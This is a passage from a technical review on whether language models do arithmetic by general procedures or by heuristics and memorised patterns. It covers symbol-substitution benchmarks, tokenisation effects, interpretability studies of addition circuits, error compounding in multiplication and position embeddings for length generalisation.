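| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07% | 5.97% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63% | 4.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model | 99.16% | 55.99% |

According to the published abstract, accuracy with symbols is at most 7.5%. But several models did better in the study's results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the sums right.

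Yan and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to generalise the rules of addition. A system that had a general method and no trouble reading the letters would score the same on both versions. But a sum counts as correct only if every column is right, so a moderate error rate per column produces a very low score on long numbers. For example, a model that gets each column right 77% of the time would solve only 7% of ten-digit sums.

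Qwen2.5-7B's results by length fit this pattern closely. The last column of the table below shows what a model would score at the middle length of each group if it got each digit column right 74% of the time, independently of the others.

| Digits | Observed accuracy with letters | Accuracy with 74% per column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
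| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The model can't have memorised these sums, and its chance of guessing an eleven-digit answer is practically zero, so a score of 3.7% at that length means it was carrying out some version of the procedure, though badly. But the same model scored only 0.58% overall in the main results, so its accuracy with letters depends heavily on the details of the setup.

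### Memory and tokenisation

Adding with letters also requires skills that ordinary addition does not. The model has to find the right table entry for every column, keep track of the carry and write the result in letters. Tokenisation may add another difficulty by joining several letters into one token. In the code above, 4238 is written as "hair", which a model may well receive as a single token with a meaning of its own. It would then have to recover the four letters before adding.

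Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, provide some evidence on tokenisation. They gave four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 336 calculations in ordinary digits and in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari, Thai and Tamil. Performance fell by 66 to 87% on average in the other scripts, depending on the model.

Accuracy was lower for scripts that need more tokens per digit. In a statistical model that also accounted for the script, the operation and the prompt, each extra token per digit reduced the odds of a right answer by about 18%. Tokenisation explains only part of the loss, because the scripts had much larger effects of their own, from a 72% reduction in the odds for Perso-Arabic digits to a 97% reduction for Chinese ones.

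The models could usually read the digits. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted numbers into ordinary digits without error in 18 of the 20 scripts. It could in principle have converted the numbers, added them and converted the answer back, but having these abilities evidently didn't ensure that a model would combine them to do a sum. Of the prompt changes that Reddy and colleagues tried, adding a list that matched each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one helped most.

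Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least accurate of the four models on these scripts but the best on Yan and colleagues' letters. Their prompt included a full addition table and a method, so the difference may come from the instructions as much as from any ability to handle new symbols.

An extra demand can look like a lack of understanding, as research on a different task shows. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) tested GPT-4 on letter puzzles that used an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did much worse than people at first. When it could run code to find each letter's position, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The code only converted letters into positions, so GPT-4's difficulty had mostly been with counting.

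Yan and colleagues tested the memory explanation by having Qwen2.5-7B write out an extra intermediate step. Its accuracy on numbers of one to three digits fell from 55.4% to 29.3%, and they concluded that memory was not the main problem. This is weak evidence, because the step also added another unfamiliar operation that the model could get wrong. They also tried a shift cipher, a code that replaces each symbol with the one a fixed number of places further along, and accuracy on short numbers fell to 1.3%. The addition was the same in both codes, so this drop must come from the code interfering with the model's reading or use of the symbols.

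A cleaner test would vary only the symbols, and *Semantic Deception* (2025) comes close to this. It uses the same five additions of three- to five-digit numbers throughout, one per prompt, and changes only the dictionary of invented symbols. The study's hypothesis is that symbols with more meaning of their own make both the translation and the addition harder. Spaces between the symbols would also make the test cleaner, because a tokeniser would be less likely to join them.

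The letter test shows that these models' skill at addition depended strongly on familiar digits. It is much weaker evidence that they had only memorised sums, because a system with a general method could also lose most of its accuracy by misreading symbols and making repeated slips.

### When longer numbers are easier

Yan and colleagues also argue that a model using a true algorithm should become steadily less accurate as numbers get longer. The preprint reports that some models' accuracy with digits dropped and then rose again, though the published accuracies look more like a plateau between nine and 13 digits. With symbols, accuracy fell steadily.

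An uneven accuracy curve can come from tokenisation rather than memorised sums. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser divides a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a number of any other length ends with a token of one or two digits. A 21-digit sum can therefore be easier than a 20-digit one, despite the extra column. Misalignment errors, in which a model adds digits from different columns, followed the same three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in Gemini, which appears to receive each digit as a separate token.

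A model that switches between methods might also treat A + B and B + A differently without having memorised either. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that Gemini Pro may use different methods for different lengths. A simple formula predicted how accuracy would fall with length for the other two models it tested, but Gemini Pro's results were erratic. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split each number into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its errors fitted the formula too. This supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it, since the new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate step.

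### Stating the rules and training on examples

If a model had a general procedure for addition, reminding it of the rules should do no harm. Yan and colleagues reported that performance fell when they gave models instructions for column addition with worked examples. The average loss was 81.2% in the preprint and 29.49% in the published version. When the model instead explained addition in its own words before solving the sum, its performance stayed close to the original level.

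These results are scores for handling carries, assigned by another language model, Phi-4. They are less alarming than they sound because they do not measure the share of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74.5% to between 38.3 and 55.1%, depending on the length of the numbers in the examples. Llama 3.2 11B's score rose slightly with one set of examples, from 17.4 to 19.7%.

The score is hard to trust because DeepSeek-V3 answered 98.9% of the ordinary sums correctly but scored only 81.1% for carrying and 78.6% for adding the digits in each column. A model that got a fifth of its columns wrong could not have answered so many sums correctly. The score must partly reflect how the model presents its work or how Phi-4 evaluates it, and a prompt that prescribes a method could change both without affecting the answer. The rule-following fine-tuning in the previous section improved answer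 accuracy, but that experiment also trained the model to apply each line of the rule.

Fine-tuning gave clearer results. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions written with either digits or symbols, then tested it on both.

| Training | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Correct solutions with digits | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| Correct solutions with symbols | 0.00% | 30.66% |
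| Preferring correct to incorrect solutions with symbols | 50.73% | 24.10% |

Training on one notation did not improve results on the other, which is good evidence that this kind of training did not teach a procedure independent of notation. The 0.00% score on digits after training on symbols is suspicious, though, because the model had previously solved most of these sums. It may have started answering in symbols even when the question used digits, which would be a failure to follow the question's format rather than a loss of the ability to add.

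The model trained on symbol solutions also did much better on short numbers. It solved 96.9% of the sums with one to three digits, 23.1% of those with seven to nine, and none with more than 12. The training data probably contributed to this. Yan and colleagues kept only the correct solutions from language models, which rarely solved long sums in symbols, so most of the examples must have been short.

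Training in long written reasoning transferred better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.2% with letters, compared with 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. With ordinary digits it did slightly worse, at 74.2% against 79.6%. Similar training raised the smaller Llama model's score with letters from 0.6% to 11.0%. This training gave the models practice at working through steps rather than new addition facts, so their improvement suggests that poor execution accounts for part of the low scores. But written reasoning doesn't always help much. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10.8%, compared with 9.3% for the standard version.

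### GPT-5 and its contemporaries

The more accurately newer models add, the less often they can give different answers to A + B and B + A. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 98.4% of its addition problems with maximum reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.0% and 82.2%. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

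Each wrong answer can affect only one swapped pair, so GPT-5's violation rate could be at most 3.2% at its higher accuracy, but up to 46.8% at its lower one. The swap test can therefore find few violations when a model reasons at length about sums of this size, though it could still be informative for direct answers and longer numbers.

Some of the errors that Bie and colleagues found in 2026 depend on the order of the numbers, though they did not ask for the same sums in both orders. When misaligning two numbers of equal length, all the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number to the left, as if it were longer. Bie and colleagues suggest that this pattern may come from texts in which people write the longer number first. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place gives 5,679,006. The same mistake with the numbers swapped would give 1,790,115. The right answer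 in both cases is 679,011.

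## How language models compute a sum internally

A model that adds column by column but sometimes makes errors can give the same wrong answers as one that relies on memorised patterns. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing one internal value at a time and checking what happens to the answer.

### Finding the parts that matter

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which work on one token at a time. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the token's hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state, which can raise the scores of certain answers.

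Activation patching is the main method for finding which parts of a model matter for a calculation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", replacing the activations of a single layer or attention head with the recorded ones. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that layer or head mattered for the calculation.

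The parts of the model that matter for arithmetic form a circuit. Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit they found by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages over many prompts. They then measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer, on a scale from 0 (every part averaged out) to 1 (the intact model). The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four basic operations, so it contains nearly everything the model needs for these problems, though the test doesn't show how the model solves them.

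### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models received each number as a single token and answered without writing out steps. The most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 97% of additions with numbers from 0 to 300.

In this model, separate attention heads copy the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the last token of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the model, its last 16 layers, then produce the answer at that token. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer correctly.

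To find out what these 3,200 neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns, which they call heuristics. A neuron may respond when

- one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain range
- one of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even
- one of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place
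- the two numbers are equal
- the answer to a division is one of a few particular results.

They assigned 91% of the neurons to at least one heuristic. The labels are approximate, because only 60% of the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron had to fit the heuristic.

For 226 − 68, some neurons in the first layer respond to numbers above 100, such as 226, and others to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. In layer 24, a neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158. Each adds only a little to the score of 158, but together they make it the highest.

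Removing neurons confirmed that the labels describe something the model uses. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons with one heuristic, accuracy dropped by an average of 29% on prompts that fitted it, from an initial 95%, and by less on other prompts. They also used the labels alone to pick out neurons whose heuristics fitted a given prompt. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose heuristics didn't fit.

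The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. This contradicted the researchers' suspicion that wrong answers occur where too few heuristics apply.

The heuristics also developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues tracked them in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to 143,000 and found no earlier method that they replaced, unlike in grokking networks, where another method replaces memorization. However, step 23,000 was the earliest point at which they found good arithmetic performance, so they could have missed an earlier replacement.

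### Whether the heuristics depend on order

None of these removal experiments compares a sum with its reverse, but the neurons' labels give some idea of what such a comparison would show. Nikankin and colleagues list four randomly chosen neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B. The table shows whether 12 + 52 and 52 + 12 fit each neuron's label.

| What the neuron responds to | 12 + 52 | 52 + 12 |
|---|---|---|
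| First number, or second number, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | fits both labels | fits both labels |
| First number from 0 to 50, first number from 0 to 100, or second number from 0 to 100 | fits all three labels | fits only the last two |
| Answer has a 6 in the tens place, or ends in 64 | fits both labels | fits both labels |
| Answer from 240 to 270, answer from 250 to 300, or a 5 in the tens place | fits none | fits none |

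Swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer, so it doesn't affect a neuron that responds only to the answer. It can affect a neuron that responds to only one of the numbers, unless another neuron offsets the change by responding to the other number in the same way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which sorts neurons by digit position, gives two examples of neurons that respond to only one number, both in the same model. One responds to a 2 in the units place of the second number, and the other to a 0 in the tens place of the first.

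The rest of the circuit is partly symmetric. In the first layer, the neurons process a number the same way wherever it appears, because Llama 3 adds information about position only in its attention heads. Later, different heads carry the two numbers to the last token, so the neurons there can distinguish them. This is necessary because the same heads are also used for subtraction, where order matters.

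*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compares the two operand orders in gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. It divides additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. The model's circuits and accuracy both differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. The paper takes this as a sign that the model does not respect commutativity.

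The difference in accuracy supports that conclusion, but the difference in circuits is weaker evidence. Gemma 2 models process numbers digit by digit, so they have to retrieve digits from different positions when the longer number changes position. This could make the circuits differ even if the model then adds the digits by the same rule.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In all three, a number's hidden state contains its position on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles. Going once round a circle takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised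 helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The brackets contain nine values, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C turns them into a hidden state.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the clock networks described earlier do for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles would be as follows.

| Steps round the circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Information about the answer |
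|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The last circle gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. They are 36° apart on the circle with ten steps and on opposite sides of the circle with two. The line distinguishes 95 from 195.

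To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in information about the right one. Patching in the full hidden state raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the hidden state did about as much harm as removing the whole hidden state.

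They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 compute the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

How the neurons build the new helix is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the clock, but could not isolate this step. The neurons may use another method, since the pizza networks also place numbers on circles but add them differently. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, because the helix for the sum influenced its answers less than those of the other two.

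The helix has the same form for both numbers, and the helix for a + b is the same as the one for b + a because the sums are equal. The steps between the inputs and the sum may still treat the two numbers differently. In the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to individual neurons, a, b and a + b each have their own coefficients, so a neuron can respond more strongly to one number than to the other. Their main patching test restored only the first number, and they did not compare a + b with b + a.

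This account is more compatible with the bag of heuristics than the two papers' titles suggest. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found neurons with periodic responses. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 implements a digit heuristic and also detects a position on the circle with ten steps. The teams disagree mostly about whether such neurons are parts of a single method.

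### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second model to reproduce the neurons' output with 30 million features, artificial units that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested these links by changing features in the original model.

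For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- The approximate path combines "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 into a sum ending in 5.

Only the two paths together give the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model has no separate step for carrying the 1.

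The last-digit path relies on what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which stores one entry of the addition table for single digits. This feature responds to a 6 and a 9 in either order. Lindsey and colleagues do not say whether order affects the approximate path, and their case study does not include a trace of the reversed sum, 59 + 36.

The same feature was active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose 36th volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before its first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

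This is good evidence that the model has not only memorised sums as strings. The model applies a single stored fact, that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, to numbers it has to work out from the context. The sum can also serve as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 and also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding without written steps. A model's description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that it adds in columns when it answers at once.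 If it writes out each column before answering, it may well use what it has written.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are success cases. The features only approximate the original model, so the two paths may be only part of what the model does. The experiment with the citation is stronger evidence than the trace because it changed the model's own answer in the predicted way.

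### Sums with variables

A small network can show more clearly whether a model reuses one method for differently worded sums. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on addition modulo 59, in which letters could stand for numbers. For example, if c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, the model should answer 36 for b + 19.

The researchers held out about 30% of the number pairs in every form. For example, if 1 + 3 was missing, so were c + 3 with c = 1 and 1 + c with c = 3. They also kept some letters from appearing on one side of the plus sign, so the network might train on 14 + b but never on b + 14. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on the held-out number pairs and 99.6% on letters in new positions.

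The paper doesn't make clear whether holding out 1 + 3 also meant holding out 3 + 1. If it didn't, a learner that memorised sums and swapped the numbers would have scored about 70% on the held-out pairs. The network did much better, but a learner that could also rearrange equations, as described earlier, could have found nearly all the answers.

The network's first layer identifies the letters in the sum, and the second retrieves their values from the assignments. The attention head turns each value into a list of numbers and adds the two lists, and the neurons receive the total. This total was nearly the same whether the sum contained numbers or letters, so the network uses one addition circuit for both. When Exoo and colleagues ran this circuit separately on all pairs of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. Its neurons showed the same kind of wave patterns as those in earlier modular-addition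 networks.

Because the lists are added before they reach the neurons, the neurons receive the same input whichever number comes first. A summing network ignores order by design, but here the attention head had to learn to give both numbers equal weight.

The network learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps and to handle most sums with letters soon after. But until about step 14,500, it failed when b was on the side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training. The addition circuit already worked, but the attention head did not retrieve b's value in those cases. A model can therefore fail on reordered inputs even if it contains a correct method of adding that does not depend on order.

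Exoo and colleagues base their detailed analysis on one training run of a very small network. A large model may not divide the computation so neatly, although there is a similar finding that Haiku reuses its last-digit feature in citations.

### Many heuristics or one procedure

The bag of heuristics is evidence that these language models do not use a single rule for addition. Thousands of neurons contribute, none gives the answer alone, and together they still get some sums wrong. But the number of neurons depends on the counting method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of only eight neurons is necessary and sufficient for addition on a range of prompts.

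Partial heuristics can also combine into a general procedure. Suppose a model estimates a sum by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 and adding the results, and also computes the sum's last digit. Rounding changes a whole number by at most 2, so the estimate is at most 4 away from the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one number with the right last digit can be that close. For 52 + 52, the estimate is 100 and the last digit is 4, so the answer must be 104, because 94 is too far from 100.

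This procedure gives the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model that memorised both steps would need only 541 facts, made up of 441 sums of rounded numbers and 100 pairs of last digits. If it treated a + b and b + a as the same sum, it would need only 286. Haiku's two paths resemble this procedure, but its features are less tidy, and Lindsey and colleagues did not measure whether its estimates are always close enough for the procedure to work.

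A model that worked this way could still fail the block test of Hu and colleagues. If the training data contain no sums of two numbers from 40 to 60, they contain no sum in which the numbers round to 45 and 50. For 47 + 48, the model could work out that the answer ends in 5, but might not be able to determine whether it is 85, 95 or 105. It would not have this problem with 41 + 42, because both numbers round to 40, as they do in 38 + 39, which is in the training data. GPT-2's failures in the middle of the block and successes near its edge fit this pattern. A simple test of this explanation would be to check whether GPT-2's wrong answers have the right last digit.

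The procedure also scales much worse than column addition to longer numbers. Column addition needs the same 200 facts at any length, but an estimate within 4 of the true sum has to be ten times more precise, relative to the size of the numbers, with every extra digit. For numbers up to 999, a table of rounded sums would need 40,401 entries. A model could avoid the table by adding the sizes directly, as the line in the helix would allow, but noise too small to matter at two digits could then cause wrong answers at three.

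## Long multiplication and longer numbers

A pupil who knows the single-digit products and can carry has everything needed to work out 47 × 36, even if the problem is new. Long multiplication therefore tests whether a model can combine familiar steps in a new way. Memorised answers also help little, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. One experiment below trains a network on 80,800 of them, or about 0.1%. If the network memorised those answers and could also apply them when the two numbers were swapped, it would still get only about 0.1% of the remaining pairs right.

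### 47 × 36 as a graph

The usual school method takes five steps.

| Step | Result | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 | 42 | 2, carry 4 |
| 4 × 6 + 4 | 28 | first row: 282 |
| 7 × 3 | 21 | 1, carry 2 |
| 4 × 3 + 2 | 14 | second row: 141, moved one place to the left, so 1410 |
| 282 + 1410 | 1692 | the answer |

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such calculations as computation graphs. Each digit in the question and each intermediate result is a point, and arrows lead to each result from the values that produced it. The 28 above has arrows from the 4, the 6 and the carried 4. The graph makes the digit products easy to count. Multiplying two m-digit numbers takes m² of them, so 47 × 36 takes four, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16.

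Long multiplication uses the same facts however long the numbers are. A learner needs 460 facts such as 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, plus the 200 column steps of addition if it adds the rows one at a time. By Hu and colleagues' definition, a model that multiplied this way would be following a rule.

Swapping the numbers changes the working in long multiplication, unlike in column addition. The rows for 36 × 47 are 252 and 1440, while the rows for 47 × 36 are 282 and 1410, although both pairs combine the same four products of single digits and add up to 1692. A model that writes out long multiplication therefore has to reach the same answer from different rows when the numbers are swapped.

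### Familiar parts of the calculation

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. They also fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on multiplication, once with answers only and once with a scratchpad. Both versions did well on problems of the sizes they had trained on and failed on larger ones. Larger problems use the same single-digit facts, so missing facts are unlikely to explain this failure, though they could explain GPT-2's failures at addition with a scratchpad.

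Dziri and colleagues took the part of the graph that led to each intermediate result and counted how often it occurred in the training data. These parts were more frequent when the model's answer was right. For example, 47 × 86 and 47 × 36 both use the row 47 × 6 = 282, so training on the first covers part of the second. The researchers conclude that the models match parts of a calculation to parts in the training data, without necessarily developing a systematic way of solving problems.

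This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Hu and colleagues' block test because it is a correlation. Short calculations recur more often than long ones, but they are also easier for a learner that follows the rule. Such a learner might make fewer slips in steps it has practised often. Removing every problem that contains 47 × 6 from the training data and then asking for 47 × 36 would distinguish between these explanations.

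### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argue that accuracy must collapse as calculations get longer. As with slips in column addition, if errors are independent and never corrected, the probability of getting all n steps right is qⁿ, where q is now the chance of getting one step right. The table applies this formula only to the digit products and ignores mistakes in adding the rows.

| Digits in each number | Digit products | Accuracy if q = 99% | Accuracy if q = 99.9% |
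|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 9 | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 8 | 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 15 | 225 | 10% | 80% |

Adding two 15-digit numbers takes only 15 column steps, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time (q = 99%) would still get 86% of the sums right. Low accuracy on long products, like low accuracy on long sums, can therefore come from occasional errors in individual steps.

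Corrections change the outcome. Suppose that after a wrong result, the next one is right with probability c. The share of right results then no longer falls towards zero but settles at

c / (c + 1 − q).

With q = 99%, the share settles at 50% if c is 1% and at 90% if c is 9%, however long the calculation is. Dziri and colleagues include such a recovery term, and their conclusion depends on it being small compared with the error rate. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes each step once, since a mistake in 282 will seldom cancel out later. It is less reasonable for a model that checks its work, which could also calculate 36 × 47 and start again if the answers differed. The rows are different in that order, so the same slip would rarely produce the same wrong answer twice.

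### Easy digits and hard digits

Some digits of a product are much easier to find than others. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6. An estimate is enough to find the first digit, because a number in the forties times a number in the thirties always lies between 1,200 and 1,911. The middle digits, 6 and 9, depend on all four digits of the two numbers being multiplied.

In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language models quickly learned the first and last digits of products but struggled with the middle ones, which gives a U-shaped accuracy curve. They call a mapping from a few input digits to one output digit a subgroup, and the curve matched how well the simplest subgroups predict each digit. The researchers conclude that the models learn increasingly complex shortcuts rather than the multiplication algorithm.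 The 2024 preprint of the same title adds that, after training, the models could identify some partial products but did not use them to reach the answer.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the middle digits more closely. They describe multiplication column by column instead of row by row. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for the first and b₀, b₁ and so on for the second. The total for column k is

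ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 47 × 36:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

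Swapping the two numbers leaves every entry in the last three columns unchanged, so a network that computed these totals would treat both orders alike.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. Trained only on questions and answers, the network got about 81% of the digits right but at most about 1% of the whole answers. It learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. A 12-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that size doesn't help, but they also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%, so the evidence supports the claim only for the small networks they trained.

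### What repaired the training

The same two-layer network reached 100% on 1,000 held-out problems when the training data at first included the written steps. In each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed another eight tokens from the beginning of these steps, until only the question and answer remained. This method, called implicit chain of thought, produces a network that answers directly. Since the architecture and the problems were the same, the network that failed earlier was large enough to multiply, but training on answers alone did not find suitable weights.

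In the successful network, each first-layer attention head picks out a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier token. Second-layer heads then collect the products needed for the current column. The network represents each digit by whether it is even and by its place on a five-step circle, much like the circles Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models. Bai and colleagues could also read the column totals from its hidden states much more accurately than from those of the failed network.

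In a second repair, they left out the written steps and instead trained the network to predict each column total alongside the digit. Accuracy reached 99%, but the column totals gave the network a large part of the method. Once it has computed a total of 49 for the tens column, it only has to read off the last digit. In both repairs, training supplied intermediate results that the network would otherwise have had to discover, though it still had to apply what it learned from them to numbers it had never seen.

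These experiments weaken the inference from the U-shaped curve. The network that learned the column totals also began with the outer digits and worked inwards, but it ended up getting nearly every answer right. A network that learns the easy digits first can still learn a complete procedure later. The claim that models find partial products without using them also doesn't hold for the network that learned from written steps.

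### Why longer numbers cause trouble

A model that has learned column addition from 20-digit numbers should also be able to add 100-digit numbers. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation, and ordinary transformers are poor at it. Much of the difficulty comes from the position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the text.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, write numbers with the units digit first, so 47 + 36 becomes 74 + 63. A standard encoding numbers the tokens from left to right, which puts the 7 in position 1 and the 6 in position 4. If the first number is 147 instead, the 6 moves to position 5. The network therefore can't find matching digits at a fixed distance and has to work out the alignment for every pair of lengths. A network that learns a separate embedding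 for each position also has untrained embeddings for positions beyond those in its training data. Rotary encodings, which many open models use, can compute a signal for any position, but the network has trained only on distances that occur in its data.

McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings restart the count at every number:

| | 7 | 4 | + | 6 | 3 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
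| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both units digits now have position 1 and both tens digits position 2. During training, the count starts at a random value up to 100, the same for all numbers in a batch, so that short sums also train the embeddings for high positions. After a day of training on one graphics processor with numbers of at most 20 digits, the best networks answered up to 99% of 100-digit sums correctly. With an earlier method, which marked matching digits with letters, accuracy ranged from near-perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums, depending on the random seed.

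The new limit is position 120, the highest that receives any training when starting values go up to 101 and numbers have 20 digits. The networks scored at least 95% on 120-digit sums, but they had no trained embedding for a 121st digit. A person who can add 120-digit numbers can add longer ones in the same way.

### Alignment as part of the rule

Abacus embeddings supply one part of column addition, the pairing of digits with the same place value. Writing the units digit first helps with the carry, because the network then produces the digits in the order a person would calculate them. The network still had to learn the digit sums and pass a carry through 100 columns, and it succeeded on numbers five times as long as those in training. This is good evidence that it learned a repeatable procedure, although McLeish and colleagues had supplied the pairing of digits.

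A simpler task tests alignment without addition. The network receives two strings of different lengths, one all zeros and the other containing a single 1, and has to copy the 1 into the same position of a string as long as the longer input. Networks with Abacus embeddings again generalised to longer inputs better than the others. Most of the remaining errors were one zero too few or too many.

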